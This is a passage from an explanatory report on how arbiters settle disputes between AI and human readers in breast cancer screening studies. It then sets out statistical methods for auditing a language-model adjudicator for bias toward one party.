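Many of the 735 cancers were probably not visible at screening. Martiniussen and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers who know about a later cancer can see 20% to 25% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. If that share applies here, about 150 to 180 of the cancers were visible in hindsight on mammograms that both readers cleared and no arbiter saw. That is more than the total number of interval cancers among women dismissed after a dispute.

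## Arbitration when one of the two readers is an AI

An AI reader can flag some cancers that two human readers would both have missed. The AI and the human reader then disagree, and the patient benefits only if the arbiters side with the AI. In a large study in London, the arbiters overruled the AI in most of these cases.

### Fifty thousand women in London

For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), Warren, Venton and colleagues selected 50,000 women from the past records of two screening centres. They excluded 44 with unclear records and 4,354 whose scans Google's AI system was not designed to read, such as women with breast implants, leaving 45,602.

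The researchers compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. The human arm used both human readers' original decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall.

Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases, 3,449 from the human arm and 5,283 from the AI arm. They saw the mammograms, any images from the previous screening, and the human readers' notes. In the AI arm they also saw boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

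People made all of these decisions, so press accounts that described the AI as the arbiter were wrong. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested an AI in a role closer to that of an arbiter. The AI re-scored findings that human readers and arbiters had already recalled. Using its scores could have prevented 30% of the false alarms, but would have lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%.

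Warren and colleagues followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screen. The table shows each arm's sensitivity for cancers found at different times, with its specificity in the last row. Before arbitration, a woman counts as flagged if either reader wanted to recall her.

| Group | Women | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
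| Cancer found at the original screen | 352 | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancer found between screens | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next screen | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| No cancer (specificity) | 44,879 | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The human arm starts at 100% in the first row because doctors found those cancers only after a human reader had flagged them.

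Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that doctors found later, and the human arm flagged 51. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21. The AI arm's lead shrank from 73 cancers to 10, and the remaining difference in overall sensitivity could easily be due to chance. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) reports that the AI can improve detection, but in this study it clearly did so only before arbitration.

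Arbitration also spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall in the AI arm, compared with about 2,300 in the human arm. Using the AI halved the number of ordinary human readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%.

### Bias, sound judgement or poor explanation

The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer and 2,307 who did not. They were right in 96% of these cases, but that is a weak measure of their judgement because cancer is so rare. A better measure compares how often they overruled the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. The first two totals below are estimates from the published percentages.

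| Women the AI wanted to recall | Total | Overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The arbiters overruled the AI about as often for women who were later diagnosed with cancer as for women who were not, so they apparently could not tell the early cancers from the false alarms. They rarely overruled it on the cancers in the first row, but a human reader had usually flagged those too.

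Trusting the AI more would therefore have led to many unnecessary recalls for each additional cancer found. The arbiters rightly overruled about 29 false alarms for each later cancer they dismissed. In the Dutch study of human readers, arbitration avoided only about 18 recalls for each cancer missed. Doctors had found those cancers after a recall, whereas a recall in London might have found nothing, since some of the cancers may have been too small to detect or not yet present.

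The AI had also often marked the wrong place. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84, none of the AI's boxes was on a cancer. Some of these "correct" recalls were probably luck. About 0.8% of the women without a cancer at the original screen had one later, so flagging 2,400 of these women at random would have picked out about 20 who later had cancer.

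In the other 48 women, the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly, and in 24 of these it had marked nothing else. The arbiters cannot have dismissed those 24 because they recognised false marks by the AI, although the cancers may have looked harmless to them.

Better explanations might have saved some of these recalls. The AI's boxes showed where to look, but not what kind of abnormality it had found or how suspicious the abnormality was, so a box that barely passed the threshold looked the same as one with a very high score. The 93 women also had an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer, and these misplaced boxes may have made the correct ones less convincing.

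The arbiters compared mammograms with earlier ones, but the AI did not. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all the women in the AI arm who went to arbitration. An arbiter might reasonably have dismissed a spot that had not changed in three years, even though it later turned out to be cancer.

The arbiters may also have been biased against the AI, and the study cannot rule this out because the arbiters always knew which opinion was the AI's. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they only "somewhat trusted" it. They were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm, but people who have just overruled an opinion will naturally be dissatisfied with it. To measure bias, researchers would have to show arbiters the same marks, attributed sometimes to the AI and sometimes to a human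 reader.

### Hiding who read first

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists in France each acted as second reader for the same 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the first reader was an AI or one of five other radiologists. They told the second reader which it was in a randomly chosen half of the cases. All the first readers' marks appeared as plain boxes, so their style would not give the AI away.

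The second reader could accept, dismiss or add boxes, and made the final decision without a separate arbiter. The study therefore shows how people review an AI's findings, but not how they choose between an AI and a colleague.

Second readers corrected the AI's errors more readily than those of other radiologists. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the AI had read first (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). The paper's abstract gives this odds ratio as about 2.05.

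But final decisions were less accurate overall when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists, and the second readers did not catch enough of them to make up the difference.

The odds ratio may reflect how easy the AI's errors were to spot rather than scepticism towards machines. The researchers randomised who read first, but not which errors that reader made. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. A harmless finding that has already misled one radiologist is probably more likely to mislead another. If scepticism were the cause, the AI's errors should no longer have been corrected more often when its identity was hidden, but Sossavi and colleagues do not report that comparison.

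When the AI had read first, second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings if they knew this and in 13.6% if they did not. These percentages include readings without an error, so the gap could partly reflect how many errors there were to correct. But across AI and human first readers together, disclosure still improved the final decisions after the researchers adjusted for whether the first reader was right. The higher correction rate fits the idea that people are more critical of a reader they know to be an AI. However, Sossavi and colleagues do not give matching rates for human first readers, so knowing the source may instead have helped second readers decide how much to rely on any first opinion.

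The second readers also dismissed 13 correct findings, all of them the AI's. These were roughly 8% of the cancers the AI had marked, and the second readers dismissed none that a human first reader had marked. They knew that the AI had read first in seven of the 13 cases but not in the other six, so open prejudice against it probably does not explain the dismissals. Most of the cancers were small masses or subtle differences between the breasts, which may have looked unconvincing whoever had marked them. Thirteen cases are too few to rule out a modest effect of knowing that the AI had read first.

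The high share of women with cancer may have changed how the radiologists behaved. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* had radiologists read and discuss 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. When the same mammograms first went through ordinary screening, sensitivity was 61% and specificity 98%. In the study, sensitivity was 81% and specificity 67% without AI, and 75% and 86% with AI support. Radiologists evidently suspect cancer much more readily when half the cases have it. Sossavi and colleagues' comparison between AI and human first readers is still fair, because both kinds of case came from the same set, but the effects could be larger or smaller in a real clinic. Their second readers also had no earlier mammograms to consult.

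### Women whom only the AI flagged

Three studies in working clinics show what arbiters did when their decisions affected patients. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, in which two radiologists and an AI from Lunit read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. At that stage they could see the AI's scores and the outlines it had drawn.

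The team's later paper, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, breaks down the results for 54,991 women by who had flagged them:

| Flagged by | Women | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
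| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The panels were three times as likely to recall women flagged by only one radiologist as women flagged only by the AI, yet they found half as many cancers in the radiologist-flagged group. They seem to have required stronger evidence when only the AI had flagged a woman. Some language models similarly defer to a labelled expert over another model.

The researchers acknowledge in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* that the abnormalities only the AI flagged may have been less obvious to a radiologist. If so, the panels might have recalled the few clear cases and dismissed most of the false alarms, and a high proportion of the patients they recalled would have had cancer even without any prejudice.

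That explanation fits less well with the women who had two flags, because at least one radiologist had seen something suspicious in every case. When both radiologists had flagged a woman and the AI had not, the panel recalled her 57% of the time, and only 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. When the AI and one radiologist had flagged her, the panel recalled her 39% of the time, and 25% of those recalled had cancer. The panels could probably have found more cancers with the same number of recalls by giving more weight to the AI's opinion, including its opinion that a mammogram was normal.

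The trial does not show how many cancers the panels dismissed, because only women who were recalled had further tests and the researchers had not yet counted the cancers that appeared between screens. As in the comparisons between first and second human readers, the researchers could not confirm that a dismissed flag was correct.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of an AI in Hungary as an extra check after ordinary double reading. If double reading ended without a recall but the AI flagged the woman, another radiologist reviewed her mammogram with the AI's marks. The AI was at a disadvantage in these disagreements because double reading had already cleared every woman under review. In routine use, the reviewers recalled 48 of 1,186 such women, and 11 had cancer. Kheiron Medical Technologies,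 which makes the AI, took part in the study.

A German screening unit instead sent the AI's flags to its regular consensus meetings. This raised the number of women discussed from 1,403 to 2,264, the number recalled from 689 to 838, and the number of cancers found from 105 to 115 (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The AI alone had therefore flagged 861 women, of whom 149 were recalled and 10 were found to have cancer.

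| Study | Flagged only by the AI | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 48 (4.0%) | 11 | 9 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 12 |

The German meetings recalled about four times the share of these women but found hardly any more cancers per flag. If the Swedish and Hungarian arbiters had dismissed many cancers that further tests could have found, the German meetings should have found considerably more per flag. But the three studies used different AI systems and populations, and a few more cancers in any of them would change the comparison. None of the studies followed the dismissed women long enough to count the cancers among them.

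The German results also suggest the type of dispute matters. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI had flagged were of a type that usually grows slowly, so finding some of them early may have made little difference to the patient. The AI missed 13 cancers that human readers had flagged, including four of the more aggressive triple-negative type. These numbers are small, but they are a reason for caution about letting an AI's "normal" reading overrule a radiologist's concern, even though the Swedish panels seem to have given such readings too little weight.

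Part of the problem is how many flags arbiters have to review. In Hungary, a stricter threshold would have reduced the AI-only flags from 1,186 to 457 while still catching 10 of the 11 cancers. With fewer false alarms to dismiss, arbiters would have had more reason to trust each flag.

### Why simulated arbitration misleads

In many studies of AI readers, researchers run the AI on old mammograms and have to guess what an arbiter would have decided in disputes that never took place.

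One approach is to reuse decisions that people made at the time. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, did this for 275,900 mammograms from Britain and Hungary. They replaced the second reader with the AI and applied these rules:

1. If the first reader and the AI agreed, their shared opinion was final.
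2. If they disagreed and the case had originally gone to arbitration, the original arbiter's decision was final.
3. If they disagreed and the case had not gone to arbitration, the original second reader's opinion was final.

Under the third rule, the simulated arbiter overrules the AI whenever the two original readers had agreed. If both had passed a woman and the AI flagged her, she was never recalled in the simulation. The AI had flagged 111 of the cancers that appeared between screens, but only 27 of these flags led to a simulated recall. It had also flagged 177 cancers that doctors found at the next screen, and 37 of those flags led to a simulated recall.

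The simulated arbiter therefore upheld 22% of the AI's flags on later cancers, close to the figure of about 24% for the real arbiters in London. But the simulation's rules fixed that figure in advance, so it would have been the same even if real arbiters had believed the AI every time. The simulation also couldn't show the harm of trusting the AI too much, because in it a false alarm from the AI alone could never lead to a recall.

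The simulation was too optimistic about cancers found at the original screen. Doctors found these cancers because the original process had recalled the women, so a simulated arbiter who repeats the original decisions can never dismiss one. Real arbiters in the London study's AI arm dismissed 24 of the 349 cancers that either reader had flagged.

Even without an AI, a new arbiter may not repeat an old decision. The London study's human arm used the original readers' opinions, but the new arbiters chose not to recall 26 women whom the original process had recalled and found to have cancer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume an arbiter would make the same decision if the AI's opinion replaced the second reader's, and that only studies in real clinics can test this assumption.

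The other approach is to assume how often arbiters would recall women. Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell used 108,970 mammograms from Western Australia, including 20,120 on which an AI and a radiologist disagreed but which had never gone to arbitration. They assigned each of the 20,120 a probability of recall, ran 1,000 simulations, and varied the probabilities for women with and without cancer.

Simulating the arbiter makes this assumption explicit and shows how much the result depends on it. Human double reading had found 6.97 cancers per 1,000 screens, and a simulated arbiter who recalled every disputed cancer would have raised this to only 7.30. Confidence in any improvement would have required arbiters to recall all the disputed cancers that screening had found and at least 63% of those that appeared between screens. If they had recalled only 80% of the cancers found by screening, they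 would have needed to recall 91% of those that appeared between screens.

The London arbiters fell far short of this, recalling only 12 (27%) of the 44 cancers that appeared between screens and that either reader in the AI arm had flagged. The AI systems and screening programmes differ, so the Australian thresholds may not apply exactly in London, but a simulation that assumed 63% would have predicted a benefit that the London arbiters did not achieve.

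The simulated programme's recall rate depended mainly on how many healthy women the arbiters recalled. It exceeded the real programme's 3.38% if they recalled more than 6.5% of the healthy women in disputed cases. Among women flagged only by the AI and not found to have cancer, the Swedish panels recalled about 4% and the German meetings about 16%. The same AI could therefore seem acceptable or wasteful depending on which arbiters' recall rate the researchers assumed.

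Simulations are still useful for estimating workload, because disagreements can be counted without being settled. Sharma and colleagues found that replacing the second reader with the AI would have raised the arbitration rate from 3.3% to 12.3%. In *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) simulated five ways of using AI and examined how it might affect people's decisions. This is more realistic than assuming AI has no effect, but only studies with real arbiters can show which of the simulated effects is right.

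### Counting the AI only when it agrees

*Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) proposes counting the AI's opinion only when it matches the first reader's, which avoids most of these disputes. If the AI agrees, it acts as the second reader and the case is closed, unless local practice is to arbitrate recalls that both readers agree on. If it disagrees, a second person reads the mammogram, and the case goes to arbitration only if the usual rules require it.

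In a simulation of 280,594 cases, the AI agreed with the first reader on 87%, so only 35,199 needed a second human reading. Of those, 5,056 went to arbitration. This was 2% of all cases, compared with 13% when the AI acted as an independent second reader and every disagreement went to arbitration. Ng and colleagues report a smaller reduction relative to ordinary human double reading, where this approach would have lowered the arbitration rate from 3.4% to 1.8%.

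The rule spares arbiters much work, but it also removes most of the AI's chances to correct human readers. In about 86% of the cases where the AI disagreed with the first reader, the second human reader agreed with the first, so the case never reached an arbiter. An early cancer that only the AI had flagged would usually be missed after this one extra reading. Such cancers were also missed in the London arbitrations, but after a joint review.

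It also leaves shared errors unchecked. If the first reader and the AI both miss a cancer, no second person looks at the mammogram, even though a second reader might have found the cancer. The German results suggest this could matter for aggressive cancers, because the AI missed some that a human reader caught.

The simulation again reused old opinions, this time from second readers who had read ordinary mammograms. Under the new rule, second readers would see only cases on which the AI and the first reader disagreed. A second reader who knew that the first had passed a woman could work out that the AI had flagged her, even without seeing the AI's result. They might look harder, or get used to dismissing the AI because most of its flags are false alarms.

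## How to measure whether an adjudicator is partial

We can't tell from the screening records whether the arbiters were biased, because nobody could show the same arbiter the same case twice with only one thing changed. This is easy to do with a language model, which doesn't remember earlier verdicts unless someone supplies them. A hospital that has enough old disputes with known outcomes could test its adjudicator in an afternoon.

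### An audit of 400 disputes

Suppose the hospital collects 400 cases in which the expert and the AI disagreed and a reference standard later showed that exactly one of them was right. It excludes disputes in which both were wrong, since neither verdict would have been correct. The AI was right in 220 cases and the expert in 180. A language model then settles all 400 without seeing the outcomes.

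| Who was right | Cases | Model sided with the AI | Model sided with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 220 | 198 | 22 |
| Expert | 180 | 63 | 117 |
| Total | 400 | 261 | 139 |

The model decided 198 + 117 = 315 cases correctly, an accuracy of 79%. It ruled for the AI in 261 cases (65%), but the AI was right in only 220 (55%). The model wrongly ruled for the AI in 63 of the 180 cases where the expert was right (35%), and wrongly ruled for the expert in 22 of the 220 where the AI was right (10%). The error gap is 25 percentage points.

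The 95% margin of error comes from adding the uncertainty of the two rates:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 180 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 220) = 0.08.

The true gap is probably between 17 and 33 points, so chance is a poor explanation.

The AI's share of wins is less useful because it depends on how often each party was right. If the AI had been right in 300 of the 400 cases and the adjudicator had kept the same error rates, it would have wrongly sided with the AI 35 times and with the expert 30 times. The AI would have won 305 disputes, only five more than it should have, even though the error gap would still be 25 points.

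The smaller group of cases limits the precision. If the expert had been right in only 20 of the 400 cases, the margin of error would have been about 21 points instead of 8. A hospital whose AI is nearly always right in disputes therefore needs many more cases to find out how its adjudicator treats experts who are right.

### When a gap is justified

An error gap does not prove bias. Suppose the AI is right in 75 of every 100 disputes, and the adjudicator's own reading of the case is correct 70% of the time, whichever party is right. An adjudicator that follows its own reading gets 70 disputes right and has an error gap of zero. One that always sides with the AI gets 75 right but has an error gap of 100 points, the largest possible.

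Always siding with the AI is the better policy here because its record favours it by 3 to 1. That outweighs the adjudicator's reading, even when the reading favours the expert by 7 to 3.

Researchers have debated the same problem in algorithms that assess people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that applying one threshold to two groups with different risks will usually produce different error rates, so the difference alone is weak evidence of discrimination. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) proposes working out how large a difference the groups' base rates can justify and flagging only the excess.

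Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, allows a similar calculation for the 400 disputes. It separates how well a judge can tell two kinds of case apart (its sensitivity, d′, which is not the sensitivity of a medical test) from how readily it gives one answer (its criterion, c). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

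Here H is how often the model sides with the AI when the AI is right (90%), F is how often it sides with the AI when the expert is right (35%), and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. These rates give d′ = 1.67 and c = −0.45. The criterion, c, is zero when the two error rates are equal and negative when the model leans towards the AI.

Some lean toward the AI is sensible because the AI was right in 55% of these disputes. For a judge with this d′, the most accurate criterion is ln(180/220) / 1.67, or −0.12. The judge would then wrongly side with the AI 24% of the time and with the expert 17% of the time, a gap of about 7 points. The AI's better record therefore justifies roughly 7 of the 25 points. This calculation assumes that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width and that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, which is often untrue in medicine.

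Moving to that criterion would cut the model's total mistakes only from 85 to about 80, but it would cut the mistakes that go against the expert from 63 to about 43. An adjudicator can therefore be quite partial and lose almost no accuracy.

Telling the model how often the AI is right may not produce the correct lean. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested how models use stated odds when they judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The study compared six open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The raw models adjusted their answers by less than the odds warranted, and most of the post-trained ones adjusted by more. If adjudicators behave the same way, a model told that the AI is usually right may defer to it too much.

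### Separating the causes

Another innocent explanation for a gap is that the disputes the expert deserved to win were harder. To separate the possible causes, the hospital has the model judge the same cases again with one change at a time.

| Change | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | A preference for the first or second position |
| Remove or exchange the source labels | Deference to, or distrust of, a named source |
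| Rewrite both answers in one style and length | A preference for certain wording or for longer text |
| Replace the AI's wrong answer with an equally wrong human one | A preference for the AI's answer, as opposed to difficulty in recognising the expert's as correct |

The hospital should first run the original prompts twice, because a model can give different verdicts on identical prompts. It can then calculate the net effect of each change. Suppose removing the labels moves 40 verdicts from the AI to the expert and 12 the other way. The labels were then giving the AI a net 28 wins, or 7% of the disputes, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The margin is small because each case is compared with itself.

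If the AI's answer always came first in the original run, swapping the order could remove much of the gap. It is better to run every case in both orders from the start and average the results.

Removing the labels may widen the gap if the adjudicator's deference to the expert label was offsetting a preference for machine-written text. Swapping the labels on the expert's and the AI's answers is a stronger test because it shows whether the verdict follows the label or the text.

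Laubrock's results suggest that a hospital cannot reliably check whether the unlabelled answers are anonymous by asking the model to guess who wrote them. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified at most 7% and 14%, respectively, of their own chat messages as AI text. But in the open-weight models, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated human from AI texts well, even though the models' answers did not. A model that guesses wrongly may therefore still hold information about the author that could affect its verdict.

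The adjudicator's own model can rewrite both answers for this test, because that makes both familiar to it. But a rewrite can correct a mistake or drop a doctor's reservation, so someone who doesn't know which answer was right should compare each new version with the original. If the gap shrinks after rewriting, a further run that changes only the length would show whether length or wording was responsible.

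The last control applies to the 180 cases that the expert got right. It adapts Roytburg and colleagues' matched wrong answers, with a person's answer as the stand-in. The stand-in can make the same mistake as the AI or a different one that is about as plausible, and using both kinds is informative. Suppose the model sides with the wrong answer this often:

- 35% of the time when the AI wrote it
- 30% when a person wrote it and made the same mistake
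- 18% when a person wrote it and made a different mistake.

About 5 points would then come from something about the AI's version, such as its wording, and about 12 from the particular mistake, probably because the model shares it. The remaining 18 points would reflect how hard the cases are for this model.

The 220 cases that the AI got right need a matching control, in which a person's correct answer replaces the AI's. If people wrote both answers in every case and the model still errs on 10% of these cases and 35% of the others, the AI's authorship does not explain the gap.

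The separate effects don't have to add up to 25 points. For example, a label may matter more when both answers are in the same style, because the model has fewer other cues to use.

### Comparing the adjudicator with people

Hospitals will also want to know whether the model is at least as good as the people it would replace. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a formal test of this that needs no reference standard:

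1. At least three people and the model judge the same cases, usually 50 to 100.
2. Leave out one person, and check on each case whether the model or that person agrees better with the others.
3. Calculate the share of cases on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is larger than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
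5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

In some hospitals, different doctors judge different cases, and *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to this situation. It repeatedly draws three human answers per case, replaces one with the model's, and checks that disagreement among the three does not rise by more than 10%. Across 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, 18 models passed in 35% with a standard step-by-step prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each pairing. On one set of images with known labels, the test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

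Trying many combinations makes it more likely that at least one will pass. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic marking in economics and medicine, tried about 56 combinations for each marking criterion. Only 42% of all combinations passed the original test, but at least one passed for 90 of the 103 criteria. Some may have passed by chance, so a hospital that picks its adjudicator this way should test it again on new cases.

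A partial model can also pass the test. If three physicians were each right in about 80% of the 400 disputes, a model that was right in 79% would very probably pass, despite its error gap of 25 points. An allowance of 0.2 is generous, and the test does not record which party benefits from a mistake. It also cannot detect a bias that the physicians share. Where a reference standard exists, comparing the physicians' error gap with the model's on the same disputes would be more informative.

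Calderon and colleagues also describe a version for a hospital with only one trusted expert, in which the model competes with less qualified people to match that expert's answers. They warn that researchers could make a model look good by choosing weak competitors.

A statistical model called Bridge can help explain where the adjudicator and people differ. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that a judge's underlying score for an answer is

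judge's score = β × human score + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × creativity + …

Each γ measures how much a feature raises or lowers the judge's score beyond its effect on people's ratings. The researchers estimated γ for six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, using two sets of human ratings. All six gave longer answers lower scores than people did. On comparisons from the chatbot-ranking site Chatbot Arena, they also gave less weight to creativity and more weight to bold text than people did.

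The length result seems to contradict the experiments in which judges rewarded padding. This may be partly because Bridge uses people as its baseline, and a judge can favor long answers but less strongly than people do. The results are also only associations, because nobody changed the answers' length while holding everything else fixed. On technical questions, which are closer to medical disputes, there were no statistically significant differences, but there were fewer of these questions.

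An auditor could add to the equation a feature that marks whether an AI wrote the answer. The feature's γ would estimate how much more the adjudicator favours machine-written text than people do, after allowing for length and style. Like Laurito and colleagues' comparison, this estimate would not detect any preference for machine-written text that people share.

### Correcting the totals

Once a hospital knows its adjudicator's error rates, it can use them to correct totals in later disputes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect tests. In the notation of the audit,

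share of disputes in which the AI was right = (share the AI won − F) / (H − F).

For the 400 cases, this gives (0.6525 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.55, which is the true figure. Suppose the same model then settles 2,000 new disputes without a reference standard and sides with the AI in 70% of them. The corrected estimate is (0.70 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35), or about 64%. The 95% interval is about 56% to 71%. It is this wide mainly because the error rates come from only 400 audited cases.

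This works only if the model's error rates are the same in the new disputes. The AI may be right more or less often than before, as long as the model is equally good at recognising when the AI is right.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't use separate error rates. It subtracts the model's average error in the checked cases from its overall result, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*:

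share in which the AI was right = share the AI won − (share the AI won in checked cases − share it deserved in checked cases).

The AI won 65.25% of the checked cases but was right in only 55%, so the estimate for the new disputes is 70% − 10.25%, or about 60%. The margin is about 5 points, compared with more than 7 for the first method. But the checked cases must be a random sample of the disputes in question. If the 400 checked cases came from another hospital that differed only in that the AI was right less often, the true figure would be 64% and this estimate would be 4 points too low.

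Neither method adds much information in this example. The 400 checked cases alone would give a margin of error of about 5 points if they were a random sample of the new disputes. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to make the corrected results more precise than human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

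The assumption of stable error rates can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B and measured each judge's quality as H − F, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Mistral Large had a similar difference, 0.09 against 0.38, so Gemma 3's answers may have been harder to mark, rather than Gemma 4 being a worse judge of its own family. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

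A hospital that replaces its diagnostic AI would therefore need a new audit, even if it keeps the same adjudicator. It may also need one when it starts handling a new kind of dispute.

In a careful application, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not, after measuring its error rates on 164 labelled pairs. The researchers calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole papers, since pairs from one paper are not independent. A hospital should similarly resample by doctor or department, because one doctor's disputes may resemble each other. The researchers acknowledge that they had to assume constant error rates.

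These corrections apply only to totals. They can show that the AI won too often, but not which patients' disputes the model got wrong.

### Working without a reference standard

Some controls work even when nobody knows who was right. If changing only the order or the labels of the two opinions changes the verdicts more than a plain rerun does, the order or labels influenced the model. The comparison doesn't show whether that influence made the verdicts better or worse, since deferring to the expert label may be sensible. A model that never changes its verdict may also be consistently wrong.

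Comparing several judges can reveal other problems. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The judges scored answers from two small models, one based on IBM's Granite and one on Qwen. The paper tested for family preference by checking whether a judge's scores favoured the related model by more than a control judge's did. It found no such preference by its criterion, nor any preference for models trained on a related model's text. The checks did reveal that some answers had been cut off, and that one judge reported hallucinations that no other judge reported.

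No expert has yet graded those answers. DeShong and colleagues point out that judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. If the control judge shares the preference, the comparison will not reveal it.

A hospital can work out a minimum number of mistakes if it knows how many disputes the AI should have won, even if it doesn't know which ones. If other records show that the AI should have won 220 of the 400 disputes, but the model gave it 261, then at least 41 verdicts were wrong. The actual number was higher, at 85, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Without the 220 figure, the hospital could not infer any mistakes from the 261 wins, and if it treated the verdicts as the truth, it would count none.

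Checking even 100 disputes would help. With the same error rates and mix of cases, the estimated gap would be 25 points, give or take about 16, which is enough to detect a large bias but not to measure it well. The hospital should draw the 100 at random and follow up all the patients, whichever way the model decided, whereas in the Swedish trial only recalled women had further tests.

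## How to arrange adjudication

An audit shows how partial an adjudicator is. A hospital can also prevent some partiality by controlling what the adjudicator sees and how staff act on its verdicts. A sensible procedure has nine steps:

| Step | Fault it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the expert's and the AI's answers independently | Copied answers and hidden disagreements | More disputes to settle |
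| 2. Put both answers in one format, without source labels | Preferences for a style, a length or a named source | Rewriting can introduce mistakes |
| 3. Have the adjudicator answer from the case notes before it sees either answer | Undetected influence from the two answers | One more model run per case |
| 4. Use a model unrelated to the AI under dispute | Self-preference and family preference | May rule out the most accurate model |
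| 5. Repeat with the order of the answers swapped | Preference for the first or second position | Twice as many runs |
| 6. Require evidence that someone can check | Fluent but unsupported verdicts | Time to check it |
| 7. Allow "neither" and "cannot tell" | Forced choices | Fewer disputes settled |
| 8. Send costly or uncertain cases to a person | Serious mistakes by the model | Experts' time |
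| 9. Check a random sample of settled and agreed cases against later outcomes | Partial verdicts and shared errors | Long follow-up |

The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, most of which used only machine-written answers. The procedure as a whole is untested.

### Keeping the opinions independent

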